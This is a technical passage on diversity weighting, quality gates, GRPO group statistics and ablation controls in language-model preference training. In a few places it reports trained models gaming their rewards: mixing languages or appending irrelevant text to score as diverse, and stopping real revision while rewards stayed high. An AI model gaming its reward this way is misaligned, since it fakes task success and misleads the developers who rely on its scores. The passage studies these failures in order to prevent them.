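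Replacing the average does not help if the embeddings miss what makes stories feel alike. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that story openings and emotional arcs still converged in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training amplifies hidden preferences in the data for particular patterns. Chung and colleagues' examples show how this can happen unnoticed. Two of the four diversified stories they print for a prompt about dragons in space open with a nervous officer reporting to a superior.

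Diversity measures can also give conflicting results for the same stories. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, trained models' stories became more alike in their embeddings, but the claims in them were still logically distinct. Anyone using a diversity weight for fiction should therefore compare openings, plots and endings directly, using measures that were not used to set the weights.

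### Why a diversity term needs a quality gate

Nonsense is easily distinctive, so a reward for being different also rewards bad responses unless something prevents it. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested this in mode-conditioned reinforcement learning, where one model answers each prompt under six numbered roles. Its method, MoDA, uses the reward

quality + λ · gate · distance to the nearest other response,

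plus penalties for excessive length, switching language and faulty formatting. The gate is 1 if the response's quality score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold adapts to each prompt, because it depends on the scores of five responses from the original model.

Suppose an ordinary good answer has a quality of 0.8 and a distance of 0.1, while an irrelevant one has a quality of −0.8 and a distance of 0.6. If the reward is quality plus λ times distance, then λ = 1 gives rewards of 0.9 and −0.2, which correctly favour the good answer. With λ = 10 the rewards are 1.8 and 5.2, so the model learns to give irrelevant answers. Closing the gate for the irrelevant answer removes its distance term, so its reward stays at −0.8 whatever λ is.

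The ablation on Qwen3-8B followed this pattern. With the additive reward, λ = 1 made responses only modestly more diverse. λ = 10 and λ = 100 made them much more diverse but lowered accuracy on general tests with the role prompts. Rewarding diversity alone produced the most varied responses, but accuracy with the role prompts collapsed. The gated reward had the best accuracy, and its responses were 77% further apart than those of the original model with the same role prompts. The accuracy figures come from tests such as maths and multiple-choice questions, so they measure whether the model stayed competent more than whether its stories were good.

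A gate works only as well as the quality score it uses. In some cases MoDA still needed the language penalty, because without it the model mixed languages to seem more diverse. When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues scored maths responses only on the final answer, their model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, such as a second maths question. They tried multiplying the diversity term by the response's similarity to the prompt, but the model then added text that was only superficially related. Using a reward model that scored the whole response fixed this.

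The danger is smaller in DPO on a fixed dataset, since the model can't raise its reward by generating new nonsense. When Samuel and colleagues removed ReDiPO's quality filter, OLMo's score on the conversation test MT-Bench fell from 7.05 to 6.71 out of 10, a drop about as large as the margin of error on one score. But a weight can still amplify bad responses already in the data. In creative preference optimisation with every λ at 1, a bizarre response that scores 0.9 each on diversity, novelty and surprise but 0.1 on quality gets a weight of 2.8, while a more conventional one that scores 0.3 on each of the first three and 0.9 on quality gets 1.8.

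In diversified DPO, the preference label is a weak gate, because the chosen story only has to beat the rejected one and both may be poor. A stricter version could use the weight 1 + g(δ_w − 1), where g is 1 if the chosen story passes a quality threshold and 0 otherwise. If story D failed the threshold, its pair would have a weight of 1 instead of 3.13. Chung and colleagues did not test such a weight, and because their reward model correlated only modestly with votes, the threshold should probably rest on a better measure of quality.

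## Prompts whose responses are few or nearly alike

Diversified DPO measures how unusual a story is by comparing it with the other stories for the same prompt. Many methods also compute weights or rewards within a group of responses, and all of them need the responses to differ meaningfully. When they don't, the score either falls to zero or turns noise into large weights.

A group of responses can lack variety in three ways. There may be too few to tell which one is unusual, their text may be nearly identical, or their rewards may be so close that they give no good reason to prefer one response to another. Responses with similar text can still have different rewards. For example, eight solutions to an arithmetic problem may share almost every word, but one may contain a slip that makes its answer wrong. Rewards can also be similar when the text is not, as when eight stories with entirely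 different plots all score about 0.7.

### How rescaling hides a lack of variety

Diversified DPO rescales each prompt's deviations to run from 0 to 1, which discards the size of the differences. Four near-copies of one story end up with the same range of deviations as four varied stories.

| Story | Deviation, near-copies | Deviation, varied stories | Weight in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0 |
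| B | 0.051 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.052 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| D | 0.053 | 0.65 | 2.00 |

For the near-copies, subtracting 0.050 and dividing by the range of 0.003 gives 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Doubling these values makes them add up to 4, the number of responses. The varied stories get the same weights. A gap of 0.001 in average distance might come from a character's name or a few commas, yet near-copy D has three times the weight of B, and A has no influence when it is the chosen story. The effective sample size of the four weights is 2.6, about a third less than with equal weights, and the group gains no diversity in return.

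When all the deviations are equal, Chung and colleagues set each to 0.5 before the final scaling, so every response gets a weight of 1 and the tie does no harm. But if three stories are identical and the fourth has one extra comma, the fourth story's deviation is three times that of the others, however small the difference, and the weights are 0, 0, 0 and 4.

When a prompt has only two responses, their deviations always tie, because each is the distance to the other response. Both weights are then 1, and diversified DPO is the same as plain DPO. The median prompt in the Reddit data has two stories, so the method leaves at least half of the prompts, and more than a fifth of the stories, unweighted. Code that checks for ties should allow for rounding error, because a difference in the last decimal place would otherwise produce weights of 0 and 2.

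When a prompt has three responses with distinct deviations, the least unusual response always gets a weight of 0 and the most unusual gets a weight between 1.5 and 3, even if all three are nearly the same.

### The effect of having at most four stories per prompt

Chung and colleagues tested how much the number of responses matters by training diversified DPO, plain DPO and DivPO with several caps on the number of stories per prompt. With higher caps, diversified DPO produced more diverse stories than either of the other methods, at similar or slightly lower quality. With the lowest cap, four stories per prompt, its quality fell below that of plain DPO.

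They suspected that the zero weights were the cause, since a small group loses a larger share of its stories to them. The version they tested, which combines meaning and style, makes this worse because a zero in either gives a weight of zero. If the two measures are unrelated, an average of 1.75 stories in a group of four (44%) have no weight, compared with 1.92 in a group of twelve (16%). The dataset's quartiles also imply that capping groups at four removes at least 134,000 of the 421,330 stories, all from the larger groups, where zeros are rarer. Plain DPO lost the same stories, so the smaller dataset alone can't explain the gap.

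Chung and colleagues tried two remedies. The first raised every weight below 0.1 to 0.1. This restored quality to the level of plain DPO but lost some of the added diversity, especially in meaning. The second kept the zero weights but chose the highest-quality winning stories when reducing each group to four. Quality then rose above plain DPO's and came close to DivPO's, but the stories again lost some diversity. With either remedy, the stories were still more diverse than those from plain DPO or DivPO.

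The success of the floor supports the suspicion about zero weights, because a floor of 0.1 changes little except that it readmits the excluded stories. A weight of 0.1 can matter more than its size suggests, because the pair keeps affecting training until the model has learned it. The result with better winning stories is weaker evidence about the cause, since better training data could raise quality whether or not the zeros did any harm.

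### Shrinking weights towards 1

A floor prevents exclusion, but it doesn't correct the false spread among near-copies, whose weights become 0.1, 0.67, 1.33 and 2. A rule that pulls the weights towards 1 when the group has little variety addresses both problems:

w′ = 1 + s(w − 1), where s = R / (R + R₀).

R is the range of the raw deviations in the group, and R₀ is a constant for the range that noise alone might produce. If R₀ is 0.05, the near-copies' range of 0.003 gives s = 0.06 and weights of 0.94, 0.98, 1.02 and 1.06. The varied stories' range of 0.45 gives s = 0.9 and weights of 0.10, 0.70, 1.30 and 1.90. The average weight stays at 1 in both groups, which a floor doesn't guarantee.

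Multiplying s by (n − 2)/n, where n is the number of responses, would also moderate the weights in small groups. This factor is 0 for two responses, 0.33 for three and 0.83 for twelve. Shrinkage takes almost no compute, but Chung and colleagues did not test it, so the formula and the value of R₀ are starting points for tuning. One way to choose R₀ is to make trivial edits to a sample of responses and measure how much their deviations change.

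### The same fault in GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that developers often use to train models on mathematics and code. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses, and a checker or reward model scores them. GRPO then standardises the rewards to get each response's advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

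Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

GRPO has the same fault as the rescaled deviations when rewards are almost equal. It gives rewards of 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704 advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as it gives rewards of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a reward of 0.704 would beat one with 0.701 only 50.1% of the time, yet GRPO pushes the two apart as hard as it would push apart responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.1 in the second group.

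Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Direct Reasoning Optimization* when they trained a model to revise paragraphs of scientific papers. Their reward measures how probable a reference answer becomes after the model's own reasoning. In some groups, no response made a meaningful revision, but the rewards still differed slightly, and standardisation turned these differences into advantages of the usual size. The trained model sometimes stopped revising altogether while its rewards stayed high.

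Exact ties are common when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers correctly with probability p, all G samples in a group get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight samples and a success rate of 90%, this is 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸, or about 43%.

| Success rate | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | Under 0.01% |
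| 90% or 10% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 99% or 1% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

In a real run, the share can be higher still. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged 16,882 steps of GRPO training on the MATH dataset with eight samples per problem. The rewards had no variance in 58.8% of steps, and this share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late.

Omitting the division by the standard deviation is a simple way to avoid inflating small differences. *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) only subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each reward. The rewards from 0.701 to 0.704 then have advantages between −0.002 and 0.002, while those from 0.1 to 1.0 have advantages between −0.6 and 0.6. This removes the false signal from groups with nearly equal rewards, but groups with identical rewards still give no signal.

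### Resampling and variance filters

DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling to avoid training on groups with uniform rewards. It samples responses to more prompts than it needs, discards the uniform groups and trains on the rest. This keeps the batch full of useful groups, but the discarded responses take as much compute to generate as the others.

Deng and colleagues give a formula for the average number of samples needed to get a mixed group by resampling the same task. For group size G and success rate p, it is G / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G). With groups of eight and a success rate of 90% or 10%, this is about 14 samples, or 1.76 times as many as in a single group. At 99% or 1%, it is about 104. If the model never succeeds, resampling continues forever, so the code needs a limit on attempts.

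A variance filter instead selects prompts by how much the scores vary within each group. Xu and colleagues sampled responses to every prompt once before training and measured how much the probability of each token in the reference answer varied between samples. They averaged this variation over the top 10% of tokens, because most tokens hardly depend on the reasoning. They then kept the prompts with the most variation, plus a few others to preserve hard cases.

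They also used a gate on whole groups. For each query, the model wrote a few yes-or-no criteria, and training skipped any group in which no response met one of them, or in which the highest-reward responses met too few. The next table shows the effect of adding the gate and then the filter, with win rates against the model before this training.

| Version | Paper revision, win rate | Medical questions, win rate | Contract review, F1 score |
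|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 57.8% | 54.2% | 80.6 |
| With gate | 61.6% | 56.1% | 80.8 |
| With gate and filter | 63.7% | 57.6% | 84.5 |

The filter kept 18% of the paper-revision queries, 16% of the medical ones and 200 of the 330 contract queries. The ablation compares the filtered data with the full dataset, not with a random subset of the same size. Part of the gain may have come from using less data, since Xu and colleagues found that training on all of the data in their large datasets harmed performance.

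Filtering once takes less compute than resampling throughout training, but the selection becomes outdated as the model improves. Low reward variance can also have opposite meanings. Eight different but equally good stories have almost no variance in reward, so this kind of filter would discard a prompt that is valuable for teaching diversity. Xu and colleagues say their method does not apply to creative writing without reference answers.

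### Choosing prompts before generating every response

Sampling often takes more compute than any other part of reinforcement learning, so it helps to identify unpromising prompts early. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (DEPO; Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small BERT-based network to predict the model's success rate from the text of the question. DEPO collects the predictor's training data during the first 100 steps of ordinary GRPO. It then generates responses only for questions with a predicted success rate between 20% and 80%, and keeps updating the predictor with the results.

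They compared the methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The accuracies below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DAPO with DEPO's predictor in place of dynamic sampling | 40.3% | 530 |

DAPO differs from GRPO in more than its sampling, so removing uniform groups can't account for its whole gain. The last row compares prediction with resampling more fairly, and there prediction gave slightly better accuracy with 41% less computation. On a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO's gain over GRPO ranged from 0.3 points on a dataset of mostly moderate difficulty to 1.5 points on a harder one.

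Even a perfect predictor would reject some useful questions. A question with a true success rate of 85% produces a mixed group of eight 73% of the time, but the 80% limit excludes it. Zhao and colleagues found that stricter filtering improved accuracy until the predictor discarded about 41% of the candidate questions, and that accuracy fell when it discarded more.

Trial samples give a more direct estimate of difficulty. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Pilot-Commit, a method in which the model first writes a few responses to each prompt. Only prompts with a trial success rate between 12.5% and 75% get the rest of the samples. The range extends closer to 0% than to 100% because difficult prompts usually become more informative as the model improves, while easy ones become less so.

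The analysis assumes that all correct responses push the model in one direction and all incorrect ones in another. Under this assumption, GRPO's update is largest when half the responses are correct. It is about 66% as large when seven out of eight are correct, so an unbalanced group is still worth using if the model has already generated it.

With 64 or 128 samples per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many samples as Pilot-Commit to reach the same accuracy. DAPO needed 2.3 to 4.0 times as many in the cases where it reached that accuracy. With 16 samples per prompt, GRPO needed 1.0 to 1.4 times as many, because Pilot-Commit's trial used half of the samples. On a 14-billion-parameter model, a training step took 299 seconds with Pilot-Commit, 248 with GRPO and 453 with DAPO.

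Final accuracy was similar whether or not the method skipped easy prompts, so skipping them mainly saves money. For difficult prompts, no filtering did slightly worse than the default threshold because it spent samples on hopeless prompts, and a strict filter did slightly worse because it removed borderline prompts that were still useful.

Pilot-Commit permanently removes a prompt once every trial response is correct. This cut the number of samples per step by 23% and left peak accuracy almost unchanged. But in a separate GRPO run, only 81.2% of the prompts that the model fully solved in one epoch remained fully solved in the next. Where forgetting would be a serious problem, setting solved prompts aside and testing them again later is safer.

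### Giving uniform groups a signal

Another remedy is to score the responses in a uniform group on something other than correctness. This keeps the samples that resampling would discard, but the model also learns from whatever the extra score measures.

Deng and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. Their reward is success + λq, where success is 0 or 1 and q is a quality score from 0 to 1. By default, q is lower the harder the robot hits surrounding objects. With λ = 0.2, failures score between 0 and 0.2 and successes between 1 and 1.2, so every success scores higher than any failure. On four tasks, the method needed 22–56% fewer attempts to match the best success rate of GRPO with the binary reward.

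They also replaced q with a random number, which breaks ties equally well but contains no information. With λ = 0.2, the random score never reached the baseline's result on a pot-lifting task, while the real quality score reached it with 56% fewer attempts. The comparison discounted successes that involved unwanted collisions. On a task of moving a can, the random score needed 24% fewer attempts than the baseline and the real one 41% fewer. This control is strong evidence that the extra score has to measure something useful. But because the random score also helped on the can task, a gain over plain GRPO isn't enough to show that a tie-breaking score is meaningful.

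*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses novelty as the extra signal for language models. A correct response gets a bonus equal to its distance from the most similar earlier response to the same prompt, multiplied by a strength coefficient γ. Incorrect responses get no bonus, so the model can't gain by making unusual mistakes.

ExTra adds the bonus after standardising the rewards, which is essential when every response in a group is correct. If the bonus were added first, standardisation would cancel γ and scale up even tiny differences in novelty to the same size as large ones. Adding it afterwards gives four near-copies of a correct solution advantages close to zero.

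When no response is correct, novelty can't help, so ExTra picks a partial solution that the model wrote with relatively low uncertainty and has the model continue from it in a later batch. Low uncertainty is a weak guide to a good partial solution, since the correlation between uncertainty and later success on the same problem was −0.23.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with six samples per problem and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 47.1% with GRPO and 52.0% with ExTra, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 73.2%. The novelty bonus alone raised these two measures by 4.0 and 4.2 points, while restarting alone changed them by +0.9 and −1.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the bonus, although combining it with restarting raised the second measure by a further 2.6 points.

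### Similar examples can still be useful

Examples with similar wording can differ in important ways in their reasoning, so discarding near-duplicates may not be a safe way to clean a dataset. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection*, studied instruction tuning, in which a model learns from single good responses rather than comparisons. They used a learned combination of quality and difficulty scores to select 30% of the training examples for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then added a filter that limited the similarity between selected examples.

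| Model | GSM8K score without diversity filter | With diversity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 55.42% | 51.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.00% | 78.62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.96% | 64.06% |

Song and colleagues suggest that the filter removed problems that looked alike but required different reasoning. The evidence is modest. With 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, each score has a standard error of more than a point, and only the drop for Mistral is clearly larger than chance would explain. Their filter also compared examples across the whole dataset, whereas a group contains responses to a single prompt. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that removing similar text is harmless, particularly when one changed number or step decides whether the answer is right.

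In preference optimisation, a pair of nearly identical responses can isolate the step that makes one of them wrong, but such pairs are prone to likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely during training. A developer who keeps these pairs should therefore track the chosen response's log-probability as well as accuracy.

### What to do with a low-diversity group

How to handle a prompt with few or nearly alike responses depends on whether it has one right answer or many good ones. The following procedure works for both preference pairs and groups in reinforcement learning.

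1. Remove exact copies and count what remains. If there is only one distinct response, no comparison is possible, so either sample more or skip the prompt. If there are two, set the diversity weight to 1.

2. Compare the differences with the noise. Score some responses twice, or with a second reward model, and make trivial edits to see how far the embedding distances move. Treat differences within the noise as ties.

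3. If the prompt has one right answer, ignore the diversity of the text and look at correctness. Keep a group that contains both correct and incorrect answers, even if the wording is almost the same. If every answer is correct, set the prompt aside and test it again later. If every answer is wrong, postpone it until the model has improved, or add a correct solution from a person or a stronger model. A novelty bonus for correct answers is worth trying only if different methods of solution are useful in themselves.

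4. If the prompt has many good answers and the responses are nearly alike, look for new responses before changing the weights. More samples from the same model may only produce more copies, so use people, other models or the base model, as Samuel and colleagues did. If new responses are too expensive, shrink the weights towards 1. A floor alone would leave the false spread in place.

5. If the prompt has many good answers and the responses differ but their rewards don't, don't let tiny reward differences decide the labels. When all the responses are good, the more distinctive one can be the chosen response. When all of them are poor, drop the group, because a distinctive poor response is still a bad example.

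## How to test whether a weight or gate helps

A weighted run can beat plain DPO even when its importance score contains no useful information. The weights may have made the updates smaller, a filter may have shortened training, or the developers may have tried more settings for their own method than for the baseline. With one training run and few test prompts, the improvement may also be due to chance. The runs in this table distinguish these causes from a score that gives more influence to the right examples.

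| Comparison run | What it means if this run does as well as the full method |
|---|---|
| Starting model, without preference training | Training added nothing on this test |
| Plain DPO with a tuned β and learning rate | Tuning explains the gain |
| A constant weight equal to the mean of the real weights | The overall size of the updates explains the gain |
| The real weights, shuffled | Any weights with the same spread would do |
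| For a filter, a random subset of the same size | Training on less data explains the gain |
| The full method without one of its components | That component is unnecessary |

All the trained versions should start from the same checkpoint and use the same number of random seeds. Starting with the constant weight or the random subset saves compute, because if that run matches the full method, the score has added nothing and the other runs can wait.

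### Tuning every method equally

Papers often compare a new method with a baseline at default settings, as the MADPO paper did. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) examined how much this matters in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a variant of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by the response's length. Their grid search over learning rates, training lengths and method-specific settings took about 86,000 GPU hours.

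At their best settings, the three methods were nearly equal. SimPO's average reward was 2.7% above DPO's, and DPO won 47.5% of its direct comparisons with SimPO. Between models at the 75th percentile of each grid, DPO won only 44.3%. Thorough tuning therefore removed most of the difference, although SimPO was easier to tune. The grid contained 24 combinations of SimPO's own settings but only five values of β for DPO, which gave SimPO more chances of a lucky best run.

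*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 alternatives, including β-DPO, FocalPO and Cal-DPO, under the same settings. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method. After correction for the number of comparisons, no alternative was significantly better than DPO on the GSM8K mathematics problems. But the test could have missed real gains, because DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. A variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about 6 points to be significantly better.

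Comparing methods at identical settings can also be unfair. Li lists a single β of 0.1, while Ahrabian and colleagues searched from 1 to 2.5 for SimPO, and *GAW-PO* used 10. SimPO came last in Li's comparison at 1.5 billion parameters but first at 7 billion. Li's experiment is good evidence that changing the loss rarely helps much without tuning. Similarly, *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that IPO, ORPO and two other variants did not consistently beat DPO on two tasks in which a model writes Amazon reviews.

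A new weight calls for new tuning, because even a constant weight changes how far a pair trains. In the simple model of *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, a pair stops learning once its gradient falls below a tolerance τ. Adding a constant weight w to that model gives a final implicit margin of

Δ = (1/β) log(wβ/τ − 1).

The paper's experiments with plain gradient descent suggest a τ of about 0.0006. With β = 0.01, a weight of 0.5 then lowers the final margin by about 28%. With β = 0.002, the same weight puts the gradient below τ from the start, so the model never learns from the pair. A developer should therefore search over β and the learning rate separately for the plain, constant-weight and full versions, with the same number of settings for each. The final test should exclude the prompts used to choose the settings.

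The training loss can't show whether two runs moved equally far from the reference model. In the same paper, runs with almost identical loss curves had KL divergences from the reference that differed several-fold. Logging the KL divergence and Δ directly is better.

### Constant and random weights: the example of GAW-PO

GAW-PO (October 2026) has unusually informative controls. It weights the individual tokens of the rejected response, because even a bad response usually contains some correct facts, sound calculations or suitable formatting. Plain DPO lowers the probability of those tokens along with that of the mistakes.

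For each rejected token, the method computes the gradient of the token's log-probability. It takes the inner product of this gradient with the gradient for the chosen response, and also with the average gradient for all chosen responses in the dataset. The larger of the two products is the token's score s. A high score means that pushing the token down would also tend to push good responses down, so the token gets a small weight:

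w = σ(−s / s_max),

where s_max is the largest absolute score in that response. The weights therefore lie between σ(−1) = 0.27 and σ(1) = 0.73. Each one multiplies its token's log-ratio inside the DPO loss, while the chosen response's tokens keep a weight of 1. To make the gradients affordable, the team computed them for a small adapter instead of the whole network. This still took 63 GPU hours for 209,000 pairs, compared with 40 for one training run, but later runs can reuse the weights.

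The main comparison used OLMo-3-7B and 11 benchmarks. GAW-PO averaged 42.0 and plain DPO 41.0, both with β = 0.1. However, GAW-PO's learning rate was five times as high, so the gain could come from the weights, the learning rate or both. A second experiment used the same learning rate for both methods and varied β. DPO did best near β = 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at β = 0.002. GAW-PO had its best average, 47.8, at β = 0.002, and this was higher than DPO's best.

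At β = 0.002, the team trained two controls. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of the real weights. The other gave each token a random weight between 0 and 1. The table shows the average benchmark score and the scores on four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GAW-PO | Uniform weight | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 75.35 | 62.40 | 53.88 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 67.79 | 64.96 | 63.96 |
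| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.98 | 68.03 | 67.86 |
| MATH | 76.63 | 76.71 | 76.61 |
| Average of all 11 | 47.82 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

Comparing plain DPO with the uniform weight isolates the effect of roughly halving the push against rejected responses. That change alone prevented the collapse and recovered much of the stability. The comparison also includes a run with a constant coefficient, which the evidence for Gate-DPO lacked.

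The uniform weight and GAW-PO apply the same average penalty, so the 2.1-point difference between them shows the effect of choosing which tokens to spare. More than half of it comes from HumanEval+, where the uniform weight trailed by 12.95 points. Over the other ten benchmarks, GAW-PO's average lead is 1.0 point. HumanEval+ scores seem unstable at this β. A version of GAW-PO that compared each token with two group averages instead of one overall average scored 63.0, almost the same as the uniform weight, while versions with four and eight groups scored 75.6.

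The random weights trailed GAW-PO by 21.47 points on HumanEval+. Comparing them with the uniform weight should show whether uneven weights unrelated to the tokens help or hurt. But the random weights were more spread out than the real ones, with 54% expected to fall outside 0.27 to 0.73, and this could explain their lower score. Shuffling the real weights among the tokens of each response would remove this difference in spread.

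The controls have two other limitations. The team ran them only at the β that suited GAW-PO best, and the uniform weight might have done better at another value. The effect of β can be large, since the uniform weight at β = 0.002 scored 3.7 points more than GAW-PO did at β = 0.1. The reported standard deviations come from three runs, but the table gives a standard deviation even for the starting checkpoint, which had no preference training to repeat. The runs may therefore differ only in how the model sampled its answers, not in training.

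The experiment is strong evidence that a weaker push against rejected responses makes DPO more stable at a low β. The evidence that GAW-PO picks the right tokens is moderate and depends heavily on coding.

### How to shuffle weights

Shuffling sample weights means randomly reassigning them among the pairs, which keeps their mean, spread and effective sample size. Weights that depend on the current model need to be shuffled within each batch at every step, and token weights within each response. If the weights correlate with response length, a second shuffle among pairs of similar length tests whether the score used to set them contributes anything beyond length.

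Shuffling can still change the size of the updates, because DPO has its own coefficient for each pair. Suppose a rule gives a weight of 1.5 to a pair with a coefficient of 0.012 and a weight of 0.5 to a pair with a coefficient of 0.088. The average product of weight and coefficient is 0.031. Averaged over many shuffles, each pair's weight is 1 and the average product is 0.050, so the shuffled run starts with updates about 60% larger. Logging this product reveals the difference, and rescaling the shuffled weights until the average products match corrects it.

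### Separating token weights from length

Token weights can also change how much a long response counts. In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) introduced OTPO, which matches the tokens of the two responses by their representations in the model. Tokens with a close counterpart in the other response get more weight, on the theory that shared content is more relevant to the question. OTPO also gives both responses the same total weight, equal to the length of the shorter one. In plain DPO, every token has a weight of 1, so the longer response has a larger total.

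OTPO gives more weight to content the responses share, whereas GAW-PO tends to spare rejected tokens that support the chosen response. These principles are nearly opposite, yet both methods beat DPO in their own experiments. A gain over DPO is therefore poor evidence for a theory about which tokens matter.

Li and colleagues ran ablations that can separate the effects of OTPO's two parts. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.

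| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.1% | 51.5% | 2,168 |
| Token matching only | 48.5% | 52.1% | 2,167 |
| Equal totals only | 52.6% | 46.4% | 1,796 |
| Both (OTPO) | 53.4% | 47.6% | 1,791 |

Giving the chosen and rejected responses equal total weight accounts for 4.5 of the 5.2 points that OTPO gained in length-controlled win rate. Token matching added 0.4 points without equal totals and 0.8 with them. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The raw win rate fell as the responses became shorter, so reporting only one of the two win rates would be misleading.

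### Size-matched subsets for filters

A filter needs to be compared with a random subset of the same size, because training on less data can work as well as training on all of it, or even better. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) found in *Insights into Alignment* that alignment methods often come close to their best performance with smaller subsets of the training data.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called DMAPO in *Less Data, Better Alignment*. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct write 54,236 responses, and three copies of Qwen3-8B scored them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. A fourth copy, the critic, looked for flaws and subtracted up to 0.15 from each score. The filter kept a response as a good example if all three scores were at least 7, or as a bad example if all were at most 4. It also required the variance of the three scores to be below 2.5.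 The team then trained with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from single responses labelled good or bad, so the counts below are of responses, not pairs.

| Training data | Responses | MT-Bench | Diagnostic win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 7.41 | |
| All responses | 54,236 | 7.05 | 72.1% |
| Random subset | 1,871 | 7.10 | 78.3% |
| Agreement of two evaluators | 5,203 | 7.22 | 84.5% |
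| Three evaluators, no variance limit | 4,297 | 7.24 | 77.5% |
| Three evaluators, no variance limit, random part | 1,871 | 7.20 | 80.2% |
| Three evaluators, no critic | 2,043 | 7.24 | 87.5% |
| Full filter | 1,871 | 7.50 | 90.7% |

Filtering by agreement between evaluators cut the data from 54,236 to 5,203 responses and raised the diagnostic win rate by 12.4 points, but the filter may not account for all of that gain. A random subset of 1,871 responses raised the win rate by 6.2 points without any filtering. A smaller dataset also makes training much shorter. In one pass with a batch size of 16, the full dataset takes about 3,390 steps and the random subset takes 117.

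Without the variance limit, the filter scored 77.5%, about the same as random selection at 78.3%, but the two datasets differed in size. In a fairer comparison, with 1,871 responses each, the scores were 80.2% and 78.3%. The standard deviations were 2.0 and 2.5 points, so this difference may be chance. The full filter's lead over the random subset is far larger.

It is unclear why the variance limit mattered so much. For whole-number scores of at least 7, only the combinations 7, 7, 10 and 7, 10, 10 exceed the limit, and for scores of at most 4, only 1, 1, 4 and 1, 4, 4 do. Yet removing the limit more than doubled the number of accepted responses, so the code may differ from the published rule. The critic's effect is also surprisingly large. Adding it reduced the dataset by only 172 responses but raised the MT-Bench score by 0.26, more than all the earlier filtering steps combined. Both results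 need to be replicated before anyone copies the settings.

The starting model scored 7.41 on MT-Bench, higher than all but two of the 12 trained models in the main comparison, ORPO (7.42) and DMAPO (7.50). On this test, the filter mostly prevented the damage caused by training on other data. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting model scored 7.85, DMAPO scored 7.80, and every other trained model scored lower.

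The diagnostic win rate also relies on labels from the same Qwen evaluators that filtered the data, so it isn't an independent measure of quality. It uses those labels to compare the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to responses. SimPO reached 87.6% on it, although its MT-Bench score of 7.23 was below the starting model's. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also used GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 as separate judges. GPT-4o preferred DMAPO to SimPO on 50.4% of 129 prompts and SimPO to DMAPO on 27.1%. But these comparisons did not include the random subset, so they are better evidence for the whole method than for the filter.

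A cleaner size-matched test comes from *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026), which trained reward models to predict the preferences of people in seven countries. The team started from a general reward model and mostly kept pairs on which it disagreed with the local label, since the other pairs offered little that was specific to the country. They also gave less weight to pairs with extreme disagreement.

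With this weighting, the filtered data gave an average accuracy of 63.7%. A random subset of the same size, 58% of the pairs, gave 60.3% over three draws, and the full data gave 61.1%. Using less data therefore lowered accuracy slightly, but selecting pairs with the filter raised it by more. The filter beat random selection by 8.2 points in Mexico but did 1.4 points worse in South Africa. On a larger reward model, Tülu 3, filtering and weighting together gave 61.8% even after tuning, while ordinary fine-tuning on all the data gave 62.9%.

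### Removing one component at a time

The same study shows why a method's parts need testing both separately and together. The average accuracies below are for the first reward model with default settings.

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 62.1% | 46.9% |
| With weights | 61.1% | 62.7% |

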